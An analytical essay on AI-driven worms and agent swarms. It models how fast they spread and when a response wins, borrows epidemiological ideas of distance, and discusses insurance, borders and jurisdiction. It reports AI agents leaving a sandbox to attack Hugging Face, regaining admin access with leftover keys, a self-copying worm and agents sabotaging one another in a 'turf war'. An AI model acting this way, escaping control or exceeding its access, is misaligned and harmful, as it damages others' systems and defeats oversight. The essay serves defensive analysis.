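The AI worms in both studies are far slower than Slammer, but a single patch would not stop them. Slammer could infect only machines with one particular flaw in one company's database software. The Toronto worm spread across Linux, Windows and small connected devices, and could use default passwords and careless settings as well as software flaws. The researchers also gave it public advisories about flaws discovered after its model's training. On three machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

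Defenders have more work to do when a worm can use several flaws. Suppose a company has fixed one flaw on 90% of its machines. A worm that needs that flaw can infect the other 10%. If a worm can use any of five flaws, and the company has fixed each on a random 90% of its machines, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the machines have all five fixes, so the worm can infect 41%. To get back to 10%, the company would have to fix each flaw on about 98% of its machines.

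An attacker may not have to choose between speed and breadth, because a model can help write an ordinary worm that runs without a model. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, mentions researchers at the company Calif who used AI models to help build a worm that spread between WeChat accounts without the victims clicking on anything. Once such a worm exists, its speed doesn't depend on how long a model takes to plan an attack. It would still rely on a fixed set of flaws, but if nobody else knew about them, there would be no patch to install. For the next few years, I think this kind of worm is more likely to cause a very fast outbreak than one that has to consult a model at every machine.

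### When the response wins

Suppose each infected machine infects b others a day until somebody cleans it, which takes D days on average from the moment of infection. R is then bD, and the outbreak dies out if D is less than 1/b. If nobody cleans anything, infections grow continuously at the rate b and double in ln 2/b days. Combining the two gives a simple condition for the response to win:

D < doubling time / ln 2, or about 1.44 × doubling time

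| Outbreak | Doubling time without a response | Average cleaning time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Under 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | Under 53 minutes |
| AI worm on household devices (assumed rate) | 3 days | Under 4.3 days |

Only an automatic defence could have cleaned machines quickly enough to stop Slammer, whereas a good security team could clean machines within four days. That time has to include detection, though, which was often the slow part in the incidents of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute contained its agents about an hour after noticing them, but its tests had started three days earlier. Hugging Face took two days to lock its attackers out. Services Australia learned of the intrusion into its Medicare statistics service after twelve weeks. A worm that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month and could double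 28 times in twelve weeks.

Owners of household devices are in a worse position than any of these organisations, because most have nobody watching for intrusions. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet (a network of hijacked machines under remote control), included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews. The owner of a hijacked TV box may not notice for months if it still plays films.

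Patching protects machines that the worm hasn't reached yet, but installing a patch often takes longer than writing it. Guan and colleagues point out that a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry, a worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, had been available for months. They expect an AI worm to be able to use a newly published flaw within hours. If they are right, the worm would be able to attack many organisations before they installed a published fix, since they first have to check that it won't break anything.

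Cleaning a machine may also achieve little if the attacker still has its password. The Toronto worm's copies shared the passwords they found, so surviving copies could retake a cleaned machine. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when its agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Changing a password takes minutes, but the defender has to know which passwords the attacker has and change them before or during the cleaning.

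Defenders can also gain time by slowing the spread. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and checking every request for access. If that halves the rate at which each infected machine infects others, defenders have twice as long to clean up. This helps more against an AI worm than it would have against Slammer, where defenders would have had 24 seconds instead of 12.

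A slow outbreak helps defenders only if they use the extra time. If each machine stays infected for longer than the limit, the outbreak keeps growing, however slowly it started. If the worm runs its model on the machines it has captured, no company can stop all its copies by withdrawing access to that model.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a lasting botnet. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, explains that Amodei had in mind a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over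 the entire internet* quotes his full sentence, which also puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei presented this as a worry about what a swarm could do, not as a prediction that one would do it.

Some parts of the claim are weaker than its assumption about speed. A worm that doubled every three days would match Kimwolf's 1.8 million devices in about nine weeks, and could in theory reach ten billion in a little over three months. But R would have to stay well above 1 the whole time, even as the easy targets ran out and governments and companies did all they could to stop the worm. The swarm would also need enough computing power that nobody could switch off, and ways into very different kinds of systems. Either a person would have to direct it, or the agents would have to pursue control for some reason of their own.

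Several critics see computing power as a constraint. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, but a swarm of agents needs models and processors. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off. If they use an open one, somebody has to pay for the computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun of Cornell University says that advanced chips are scarce and that agents would need human help to get many more of them.

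Agents could try to steal computing power or rent it. The Toronto worm was designed to use its victims' processors, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of new technologies, suggests that an agent could arrange to run on an outside company's hardware, where its developer could not unplug it. These replies weaken Lee's objection more for small models than for large ones, and it still holds for a swarm that needs the best models. The agents at Hugging Face ran on leading models, and Amodei was worried about something more capable still, while models small enough to run on a TV box can't yet reliably copy themselves.

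Vishal Misra of Columbia University objects that the internet connects networks with many operating systems and routers from many manufacturers, so "there is no central switch to flip", as he told CBS News. This variety was a stronger defence against worms with one fixed method than it would be against a worm that adapts. Still, the Toronto experiment covered only 33 machines, all deliberately vulnerable. An attacker could also target what different networks have in common. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

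People also disagree about what the attack on Hugging Face proves. Misra says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do in a test environment with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls it negligence. These points and the missing safety filters are good reasons not to treat the attack as a small version of a takeover. They matter less if a person starts the swarm on purpose, since criminals can choose models without filters. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, has said that some attackers switched to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them.

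Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown the steps from concept to reality. Zhou and Freeman's October post was an early attempt to show some of those steps, and experts again disagreed about it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in it, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways into unfamiliar devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said it was possible but not certain that models would spread on their own, and that nobody yet knew how likely it was.

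Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget he would have expected to start worrying seriously about self-replicating models in the summer of 2027, a little later than Anthropic. Bailey also expects them to appear, but thinks they will mainly change the economics of attack and defence. Mirai, a botnet he studied, already ran on many kinds of device in 2016, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. AI could do that work, though Bailey doesn't think Anthropic has shown this convincingly.

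Both men's forecasts could come true even if Amodei's is wrong, because a model that can copy itself is still a long way from controlling the internet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. A botnet can do enormous damage without controlling most of the internet. The Mirai botnet, made up of everyday devices such as routers and cameras, knocked Amazon, PayPal and Twitter offline for many users in the United States and Europe by overloading one company that directs internet traffic. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", referring to a larger version of the Hugging Face attack.

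## Whether distance has a counterpart in software networks

An explosion does less damage the farther away it is. Applying the term "blast radius" to software suggests that systems close to a compromised agent are in the most danger and that remote ones are fairly safe. This is true only if software has some kind of distance over which harm weakens, or at least takes longer to arrive.

### Why explosions have a radius

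A bomb releases a fixed amount of energy, and the blast wave spreads it through a growing volume of air. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the energy per cubic metre falls quickly as the wave moves outwards. The distance at which the blast can still break a window therefore grows only with the cube root of the charge, W:

radius ∝ W^(1/3)

Ten times the charge gives about 2.15 times the radius, and doubling the radius takes eight times the charge.

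If each affected system in a network passes the harm to five new ones, the first hop affects 5 systems, the second 25, the third 125 and the fourth 625, for a total of 780. Four fifths of them are in the fourth hop, the farthest from the source. The fourth hop is no weaker than the first unless the message degrades, because copying a file takes nothing away from the original. Each infected system also supplies its own energy, instead of sharing a fixed amount released at the source as in a bomb blast.

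Nodes in networks like this are also usually only a few hops apart. *Network Geometry* (Boguñá, Bonamassa and colleagues, 2020) describes small-world networks, in which the average distance between two nodes grows with the logarithm of the network's size, or more slowly. If each system leads to five new ones at every hop, reaching a billion systems instead of a million takes only about four more hops. In ordinary space, a sphere needs ten times the radius to hold a thousand times as much.

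The blast radius in *Recursive Governance* (2026) includes everything downstream of a failure, however many hops away, as a permission graph does. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) counts only what is within a set number of hops. That limit resembles a radius, but an engineer has to choose it.

### When the message weakens

Some messages weaken as they pass from one agent to the next. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, tested chains of three agents on 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials. Every agent read the same background material, judged on a scale from −1 to +1 whether voters should remove the official, and passed its verdict and reasons to the next. The first agent also read ten real social media comments, mostly in favour of recall. These moved its verdict by 0.171 towards recall.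 The second agent's verdict moved by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, less than half the first agent's shift.

The influence faded because each agent had evidence of its own. When an agent received a verdict that differed from its own unaided judgement, it changed that verdict 42% of the time, and it made larger changes when the disagreement was larger. Most of the influence came from the reasons agents passed on. In chains where agents passed on only the verdict and their confidence in it, later agents ended up 0.021 from their unaided judgement, compared with 0.097 when they also received the reasons.

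An agent that installs a package or copies a file makes no such comparison, so there is little to weaken the harm. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports that in relays of several agents, accurate copying matters more than good writing. *AgentWorm* found the same contrast between attacks that agents had to write out again and attacks that pointed to an intact copy stored elsewhere.

Harm that weakens at each hop doesn't necessarily have a limited radius either. Suppose each agent in Hsu and colleagues' experiment had five readers instead of one, and the shift shrank at the same rate. The five agents at the first hop would have a combined shift of 0.53, and the 25 at the second hop 1.95. That second total is eleven times the first agent's shift, even though each of the 25 verdicts would have moved less than half as far. The total would shrink only if the effect on each agent fell by more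 than a factor of five at every hop.

### Fronts that advance at a steady speed

Distance could still delay the harm, even if it doesn't reduce it. In 1937 the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how fast an advantageous gene would advance through a population. In 1951 John Skellam applied similar mathematics to the spread of animals and plants, including muskrats in central Europe.

In these models, a population grows at a rate r where it is still sparse, and its members wander at random. The diffusion coefficient D describes how quickly the wandering spreads them out. Ahead of the front, where the density u is low,

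∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + ru

Suppose the front keeps its shape as it moves, so that u = e^(−s(x − vt)). Here v is the speed and s is how steeply the density falls off ahead of the front. Putting this into the equation gives v = Ds + r/s, which is smallest when s = √(r/D). A population that starts in one place settles at that minimum speed:

v = 2√(rD)

If r is 1 per year and D is 25 square kilometres per year, the front advances 10 kilometres a year for as long as there is new ground. The area behind it grows with the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. *Saving Human Lives* (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014) notes that researchers have successfully applied such models to the spread of the Black Death across Europe in the 14th century.

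The formula fails when a few individuals travel very far. If one infected person in a thousand flies to another continent, the first such flight comes after the number of cases has doubled about ten times, and it starts a second outbreak there. Both outbreaks then send out more travellers, and soon there is no single front. In 2003 SARS spread from mainland China to Hong Kong and shortly afterwards appeared in Canada, the United States and Europe.

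Internet worms rarely spread outward in a front. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* points out that they have no counterpart to travel, because an infected computer stays where it is and infects distant machines directly. Slammer picked addresses at random, so a server in the next room was no more likely to be targeted than one in another hemisphere.

Physical distance matters when malware travels by short-range radio. *Spatial Networks* (2010) describes a phone virus that can spread by Bluetooth only to phones within about 10 to 30 metres. It also describes simulations of malware passing between neighbouring wifi routers in seven American urban areas. In the Chicago simulation, the malware spread rapidly within hours and had infected about 40% of the routers after two weeks. Encrypted routers and gaps between buildings could slow such an outbreak, but they would not stop a worm that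 could also use the internet.

### Distance measured by traffic

For diseases that travel by air, Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, replaced kilometres with a measure they call effective distance. If P is the share of the passengers leaving one airport who fly to a particular other airport, the length of that link is

d = 1 − ln P

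The more traffic a link carries, the shorter it is. The length of a route is the sum of its links' lengths, and the effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route between them. Link lengths are calculated with a logarithm because probabilities multiply along a route, while lengths have to add up.

Suppose 1% of the passengers leaving city A fly directly to city B. That link has a length of 1 − ln 0.01, or 5.6. Half of A's passengers fly to a hub, and half of the hub's passengers fly on to B. Each of those links has a length of 1.7, so the route through the hub has a length of 3.4. Because that route is shorter, an outbreak in A will probably reach B through the hub.

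Effective distance also depends on direction. If a small airport sends 80% of its passengers to a hub, the effective distance from the airport to the hub is 1.2. If the hub sends 0.1% of its passengers back, the distance from the hub to the airport is 7.9. A disease therefore tends to spread faster from a remote town to the hub than from the hub to the town. In Humboldt-Universität's press release *The Hidden Geometry of Global Contagion*, Brockmann says that from Frankfurt, cities such as London, New York and Tokyo are effectively no farther away than Bremen, Leipzig or Kiel.

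### How well it predicted arrival times

Brockmann and Helbing first simulated a pandemic that began in Hong Kong and spread through 4,069 airports. Geographic distance explained 34% of the variation in when the disease arrived, while effective distance explained 97%. The outbreak looked like scattered dots on a map, but when plotted by effective distance from Hong Kong, it formed a regular front moving at a constant speed, much like Fisher's.

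Brockmann and Helbing also examined real outbreaks. In the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, geographic distance from Mexico explained only 4% of the variation in arrival times among 140 countries. It was also a poor predictor for SARS in 2003. For both outbreaks they report a clear linear relationship between arrival time and effective distance, but give no R². They plot the correlation between the two for each possible country of origin, on scales that end at about 0.9 for H1N1 and 0.5 for SARS. Squaring those figures suggests that effective distance explained at most about 80% of the variation for H1N1 and 25% for SARS. For H1N1 that is far more than geographic distance explained, but both figures are below the 97% from the simulation.

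The measure is useful at the start of an outbreak, when nobody yet knows how infectious the disease is. How fast the disease spreads depends on the disease, but the speed cancels out when comparing arrival times in different places. If one city is at a distance of 6 from the source and another is at 9, the disease should take one and a half times as long to reach the second.

Investigators can also work backwards to find an outbreak's origin, because the outbreak forms a regular front only when they measure distance from where it began. This method identified Mexico as the origin of H1N1 from several weekly snapshots, though by week 29 of 2009 it wrongly pointed to the United States. Brockmann and Helbing also applied it to a 2011 outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany, which came from contaminated sprouts and killed 53 people. Instead of flights, they used an estimated network of food deliveries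 between 412 districts. The method identified the right district, Uelzen, in the first three of four weeks, although several other districts scored nearly as well.

One weakness of the measure is that it considers only the shortest route. Suppose an agent divides its messages equally among ten others, and each of those sends half of its messages to the same target. Each route then has a length of 5.0, so the measure gives a distance of 5.0 whether there are ten routes or one. *Effective Distances for Epidemics Spreading on Complex Networks* (Iannelli, Koher and colleagues, 2017) instead adds up the probabilities of all walks, with long walks counting for less. In this example, the ten routes together give a distance of 2.7. The change raised R² from 0.96 to 0.99 in a simulated epidemic from São Paulo, and from 0.94 to 1.00 in a network with randomly placed links, where parallel routes matter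 more. The researchers did not test it on a real outbreak.

They also show that the 1 in Brockmann and Helbing's formula is a special case. In general it should be

δ = ln(g/α) − 0.577

where g is the net rate at which infections grow within a city and α is the rate at which people leave it. With the rates in the São Paulo simulation, δ is 1. If growth were a hundred times as fast compared with travel, δ would be 5.6. In the example of the two cities, the direct link would then have a length of 10.2 and the detour 12.6, so the direct link would be nearer after all. Each stop on the way costs more, because the infection goes through more doublings there before anyone carries it on. A map of traffic is therefore not quite enough to say which systems are close. Somebody would also have to measure how harm builds up inside each system before it moves on.

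### What would count as traffic between agents

Agents affect one another through messages, shared files, credentials and common software packages, and only messages behave much like airline passengers.

Dividing air traffic into shares makes sense because a passenger who flies to London can't also fly to Tokyo, but a shared file reaches all its readers. If a file has one reader, that reader's share is 1 and the effective distance is 1. If it has a hundred readers who read it equally often, each has a share of 0.01 and an effective distance of 5.6, though each is as likely to read a harmful file as the single reader was. For files, a better measure would start from how often each agent reads them. The derivation by Iannelli and colleagues starts from a rate of this kind and converts it to shares by assuming that people leave every city at the same rate.

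Credentials cause the opposite error. If an agent holds an administrator password it has never used, the link between the agent and the system the password opens has no traffic, so its effective distance is infinite. But a hijacked agent could use the password immediately. A permission graph would show this link, which may be the most dangerous in the network, but an engineer who relied on traffic records would overlook it.

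A popular package is one link away from every machine that installs it. The publisher does not have to choose between machines, and each one receives the package when it next updates. The package's traffic would forecast arrival times reasonably well if somebody knew every machine's update schedule.

Epidemiologists can estimate traffic that nobody has counted. In *Networked Infectiousness*, Najem, Klushin and Touma (2025) estimated the traffic between more than 1,500 localities in Lebanon from their populations and the distances between them in kilometres. In their simulated epidemic, the farthest localities were at an effective distance of about 11.4 from Beirut. Populations and physical distances can't be used to estimate how often one agent reads another's files, so an operator would need logs of what each agent read and when.

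Traffic also doesn't measure whether the agent receiving a message obeys it. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how strongly one agent's preferences as an evaluator influence another agent. The average coefficients for different pairs ranged from 0.143 to 0.304. Some agents influenced others more than they were influenced, so distances based on these coefficients would depend on direction, as they do between airports. But the measurements were noisy. When coin flips replaced the evaluators, the average was still 0.134, compared with 0.202 for the real ones, so much of the apparent influence could have come from the procedure.

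### No test on agent networks yet

Helbing said in 2013 that he expected the theory to help explain how computer viruses spread. Nobody appears to have published a test of effective distance on a network of AI agents, so it is unknown whether it would predict the order in which harm reaches them.

The closest experiment measured distance within the activity log of a single agent. In *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, Hossain and Haldar (2026) examined how far a planted instruction was from a sensitive action, such as sending an email. They first counted the steps between the two, then allowed for shortcuts, such as when an agent saves a note at step 6 and opens it again at step 24. Across 454 pairs, the median distance was 23 without shortcuts and 12 with them. Part of that difference came from treating a tool request and its own result as directly linked. Without those links, the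 median gap between the two measures fell from nine steps to three.

Attacks were not clearly more likely to succeed when the distance was shorter than the step count suggested. The choice of model mattered far more. Attacks succeeded in 69% of runs with GPT-4o and in none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hossain and Haldar also tried blocking any sensitive action that came too close to untrusted text. When the rule included shortcuts, it stopped five attacks that it missed using step counts, without blocking any more legitimate actions, but five cases are too few to rule out chance.

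Other experiments vary the shape of the network without measuring distance through traffic. *Topology Matters* (2025) gave one agent in each group private information and found that densely connected groups leaked more of it than sparse or hierarchical ones. Dense groups have both shorter routes and more of them, so the result can't separate the effect of distance from that of having many contacts.

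*Share-Borne AI Virus* records which assistant infected which and when, so its outbreaks could be used to test whether effective distance predicts the time of infection. Researchers could calculate each assistant's effective distance from the seeds using file traffic from before the attack, then compare it with when that assistant was infected. They would also need to test a plain count of hops, because if hops predicted the order just as well, the traffic data would be unnecessary.

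### Insurers and losses that are far apart

Property insurers depend on distance. Suppose an insurer covers 100 towns, each with a 1% chance per year of a storm that costs €10 million. Its average loss is €10 million a year wherever the towns are. If the towns are far enough apart for their storms to be independent, the loss exceeds €50 million in fewer than one year in a thousand. If they are so close together that one storm hits them all, the insurer loses €1 billion in one year out of a hundred. A reserve of €50 million would therefore almost always be enough if the towns were far apart, but a single storm would ruin the insurer if they were close together.

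Spreading the towns out works because a storm has a limited width and weakens as it moves. A hurricane in Florida does not damage houses in Japan, though the risks are not fully independent, because climate patterns can raise them in several regions in the same year.

A fault in shared software is not limited by distance and can cause losses on several continents on the same day, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. Two companies on the same street that use unrelated software may be safer to insure together than two distant companies that use the same software. Location still matters somewhat when a supplier updates one region at a time.

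The insurers' rule would still fail if effective distance replaced kilometres, because two companies that never exchange traffic are infinitely far apart by that measure, yet both may be one link away from the same supplier. An insurer would have to look for common suppliers and limit how much of its total cover depends on any one of them, much as property insurers limit their exposure to a single stretch of coast. Finding common suppliers is harder than finding locations on a map, because a customer may not know which model is inside the products it buys.

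By late 2025 some insurers were preparing to exclude AI losses from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drew up optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. These steps show that insurers feared AI losses, but they are not evidence that insurers had already paid large claims.

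An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims at once. WR Berkley's proposed wording went much further and would have excluded claims involving any use of AI. An exclusion that broad also removes cover for one company's isolated error, which an insurer could pool with unrelated losses.

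## Territory and borders as descriptions of software

Two houses ten metres apart can be in different countries, with different police and courts. A border can therefore matter even when distance doesn't, so software might have borders even though physical distance is a poor guide to where harm will spread next. Whether software has borders depends on which of at least three meanings of "territory" people use.

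In law, territory is a fixed area that a state rules. Only that state may make arrests or seize property there. If software had territory in this sense, every system would be in one identifiable country, whose authorities would have exclusive control over it.

In zoology, a territory is an area that an animal defends. In 1943, William Burt distinguished this area from the animal's home range, which is everywhere it goes to feed, mate and raise young. Animals often share parts of their home ranges but try to keep rivals out of their territories. An agent's home range would be the systems it uses, and its territory would be any systems from which it tried to exclude other agents.

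People in security often picture a territory as a bounded place, like a walled town, that is easier to guard than to enter. This picture implies that software has a perimeter, that an attacker has to cross it, and that defenders can mostly trust whatever is already inside.

### Where the comparison with physical space breaks down

*Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) examines the comparisons that governments and security experts rely on. One of its objections is that people made the "geography" of computer networks and can change it. An owner can switch off a machine or rewrite a program, and actions that were impossible become possible. Physical terrain usually changes slowly, but an administrator can give an agent access to 400 more servers in a single morning, so any map of what the agent can reach needs a date.

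They also reject the picture of an attacker who breaks through a wall. They follow the defence analyst Martin Libicki, who wrote that "there is no forced entry in cyberspace", because a destructive message can only get in along a path that lets it through. Unlike a burglar, who can get through any door with a strong enough drill, an attacker cannot force a message into a computer that has no way of receiving it. A defender should therefore spend less time thickening walls and more time finding out which paths exist.

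Libicki's point fits prompt injection well. The injected text arrives by email because the agent's owner let it read email. The point is less comforting for software flaws, which are paths that nobody meant to create. It also leaves out one kind of brute force, in which an attacker sends a server so much traffic that it stops working, without getting inside.

Another common comparison treats the internet as a commons like the high seas, which belong to no country. Betz and Stevens reply that a person, company or country owns every physical part of the internet, and that these parts lie inside states that can exercise authority over them. (Satellites and cables under the high seas are exceptions.) This objection weakens the comparison with the sea but supports the lawyer's idea of territory.

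Graham (2015), in *The problem with “cyberspace”*, argues that the word "cyberspace" is an inaccurate spatial metaphor that affects how policymakers imagine the relations between people, information, code and machines. In *there is no such thing as offline or online* he adds that people stay where they are when they use digital tools, and that there is no online space for them to move into.

The same is true of most agents, which makes "escape" a misleading word for what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents' requests got out of the sandbox and reached Hugging Face, but nobody has reported that the agents copied their own model anywhere else. OpenAI could end the test by switching it off. A worm that installs its model on a captured machine has escaped in a fuller sense, because switching off the original doesn't stop the copy. A response team most needs to know whether the model has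 been copied to another machine, and an incident report that says only that an AI "escaped" leaves this out.

### Who gets the job of responding

The US military describes the internet and related systems as a "domain" of conflict, like land, sea, air and outer space. Branch (2020), in *What's in a Name?*, calls this a foundational metaphor, a comparison that people accept by using a label, without anyone stating it outright.

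According to Branch, the language was essential to expanding the military's role in cybersecurity, and groups within the Defense Department used it to support the creation of US Cyber Command. The argument may have been that if the internet is a domain of conflict, the armed forces must be able to fight there, and forces that fight need a commander. Betz and Stevens describe similar claims by air forces, which presented themselves as the natural service to take charge of air, space and cyberspace together.

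"Essential" is a strong word for the effect of language. Foreign hacking was a growing problem in those years, and the military would probably have gained some role in dealing with it whatever metaphor people used. The metaphor seems more likely to have affected how large that role became and which part of the government got the money.

Potter (2025), in *Naming is framing*, argues that cybersecurity's problems with language are now recurring in AI governance, and that better terms are central to good regulation. New terms won't fix a badly isolated test environment, but they may change whom people hold responsible for it. The WannaCry worm of 2017 is a good example, because at least four parties had some share in the damage. Each of the metaphors that people have proposed for computer security draws attention to a different one:

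- If it was an act of war, the blame falls on the attackers, whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea.
- If it was a disease, attention moves to hospitals and other victims that had not installed the available patch.
- If computer networks are an ecosystem that everyone shares, the US National Security Agency did wrong by finding the flaw and keeping it secret.
- If they are infrastructure, like a bridge, Microsoft should have built Windows more safely.

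All four descriptions fit the facts, but war fits the agent incidents of 2026 worst, because it requires an enemy and nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face. Infrastructure fits them better because it directs attention to whoever built the test environment and whoever inspected it. The infrastructure description would be less useful against a criminal who deliberately set agents loose.

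The comparison with disease can also hide the fact that people write computer viruses, often for political reasons, as Betz and Stevens warn. This objection is becoming somewhat weaker for AI. The self-copying injections that OpenAI found while training its models had no human author, so asking who wrote them and why would not have helped an investigator much.

### Borders that something enforces

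National borders can restrict network traffic, so critics of spatial metaphors can overstate their case. During a flood of hostile traffic in 2007, Estonia temporarily blocked connections from abroad. China's national firewall is a permanent barrier, though Betz and Stevens point out that people easily get past it. They also argue that its main purpose is to slow the arrival of political ideas, not to protect computers from attack.

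That distinction between ideas and attacks is harder to maintain once agents read the web. Text that could only persuade a person can work as an instruction to an agent, so a filter that blocks a page also blocks any prompt injection in it. National censorship would still be a very crude way to protect agents, because it blocks pages for political reasons and lets through injections in pages on any subject the censors allow.

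In software, a border is anything that can refuse a request, such as a router, a password check or a person who has to approve an action. It can coincide with a country's border if the government controls the routers there, as Estonia's case shows, but it doesn't by default. It also works only on traffic that passes through it, so blocking foreign connections would not have stopped attacks from hijacked computers inside Estonia. The blocking also cut Estonian websites off from legitimate visitors abroad.

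A national border that nothing enforces does not slow an AI agent down, but it still helps determine which country's courts can hear a case about harm the agent causes.

### An agent in one country and files in another

An agent from OpenAI, an American company, got into the Medicare statistics service of Services Australia and opened the agency's files. A strict idea of territory would require the harm to have happened in only one of the two countries.

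The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) sets out how existing international law might apply to computer operations. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre. It isn't binding, but governments and scholars often consult it. Under its rule on territorial jurisdiction, a state may act on computer activities that begin or end on its territory or have a substantial effect there. If the agent ran in the United States and the server was in Australia, both countries would have a territorial claim to jurisdiction.

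The manual also says that a state must not violate another state's sovereignty by computer. This rule would not help Australia much, because it binds states and OpenAI is a company. The intrusion would break the rule only if the US government were legally responsible for what the agent did. The experts did not agree on whether an intrusion violates sovereignty if the system keeps working. The agent in this case read files and left a small one behind.

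Domestic law comes closer, because Australia's Criminal Code applies to hacking from abroad if a result of the conduct occurs in Australia. But unauthorised access is a crime only if a person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says nobody there knew about this access until weeks later. When agents cause harm that nobody directed, the lack of human intention may be a greater obstacle to a criminal case than the border. A civil claim for negligence would not require that intention, but Services Australia would have to show what it had lost.

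The location of the files can also be unclear. In *The Un-Territoriality of Data* (2015), the legal scholar Jennifer Daskal argued that rules based on territory rest on the assumptions that we can tell "here" from "there" and that the difference matters. Data weakens both assumptions because it crosses borders quickly, by routes that nobody chose, and a company may store it far from the people who use it. Daskal was writing about government searches, but her argument also applies to intrusions by agents.

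It makes more sense to base jurisdiction on whose records were in a file and who suffered the harm than on where the file was stored. Suppose an agency's cloud supplier keeps one copy of a file in Sydney and another in Singapore, and moves readers between them to balance the load. An AI agent that opens the file at 9 a.m. gets the Sydney copy, but at 10 a.m. it would have got the Singapore copy. If the law went by the file's location, opening it an hour later would move the case to another country, even though the agent, the agency and the people in the records were the same.

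Under that approach, a developer whose agents affected organisations in 40 countries could face 40 sets of laws, some of them contradictory. A court with the right to hear a case may also be unable to get the evidence, because the records of what an agent did are usually on its developer's machines. A foreign police force generally needs the help of the developer's own government to seize them, which can take months. A developer may cooperate anyway if it wants to keep doing business in the country, as OpenAI did when its chief strategy officer answered questions at an Australian parliamentary hearing.

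### Software aimed at one country

Malware aimed at one country can spread well beyond its borders, as Stuxnet did before the age of AI agents. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It spread on USB sticks and through local networks. By late September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

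Almost none of those 40,000 were seriously harmed. Stuxnet checked each machine for particular industrial controllers connected to particular motor drives, and interfered only where it found them. Its builders had defined their target by its equipment, which happened to be in Iran. Stuxnet's realised reach is therefore very large if an analyst counts infections, but very small if they count sabotaged plants.

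NotPetya, which struck in June 2017, had no such check. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, targeted Ukraine by putting it into an update for M.E.Doc, a program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. But foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used M.E.Doc too, and once inside a company, NotPetya spread through the internal network on its own. It wrecked computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

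Maersk had to reinstall around 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, most of them far from Ukraine. The malware could spread from Ukraine to other countries because Maersk's offices were already on one network.

A program cannot tell which country a system belongs to unless somebody gives it a test to apply, and every available test is indirect. A server's address shows roughly where the server is, but its owner may be elsewhere. A website's language is even less reliable. If an operator tells an agent to work only on Australian systems, the agent may well wrongly exclude an Australian agency that rents servers in Singapore, or wrongly include a Singaporean bank that rents them in Sydney. A deployment scope that lists the servers one by one takes longer to write, but the agent then doesn't have to guess which systems are Australian.

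### Three agents and one program

AI agents can fight in ways that look a lot like animals defending territory. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers started three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. They told the copies to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

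Anthropic calls the result a "turf war". The agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' with increasingly aggressive code, some of which copied itself. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of accounts and disguised code as a rival's.

How the fights ended depended on the model. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent locked out the rest or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent first won by force and then gave back what it had taken. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can also take forceful action more quickly.

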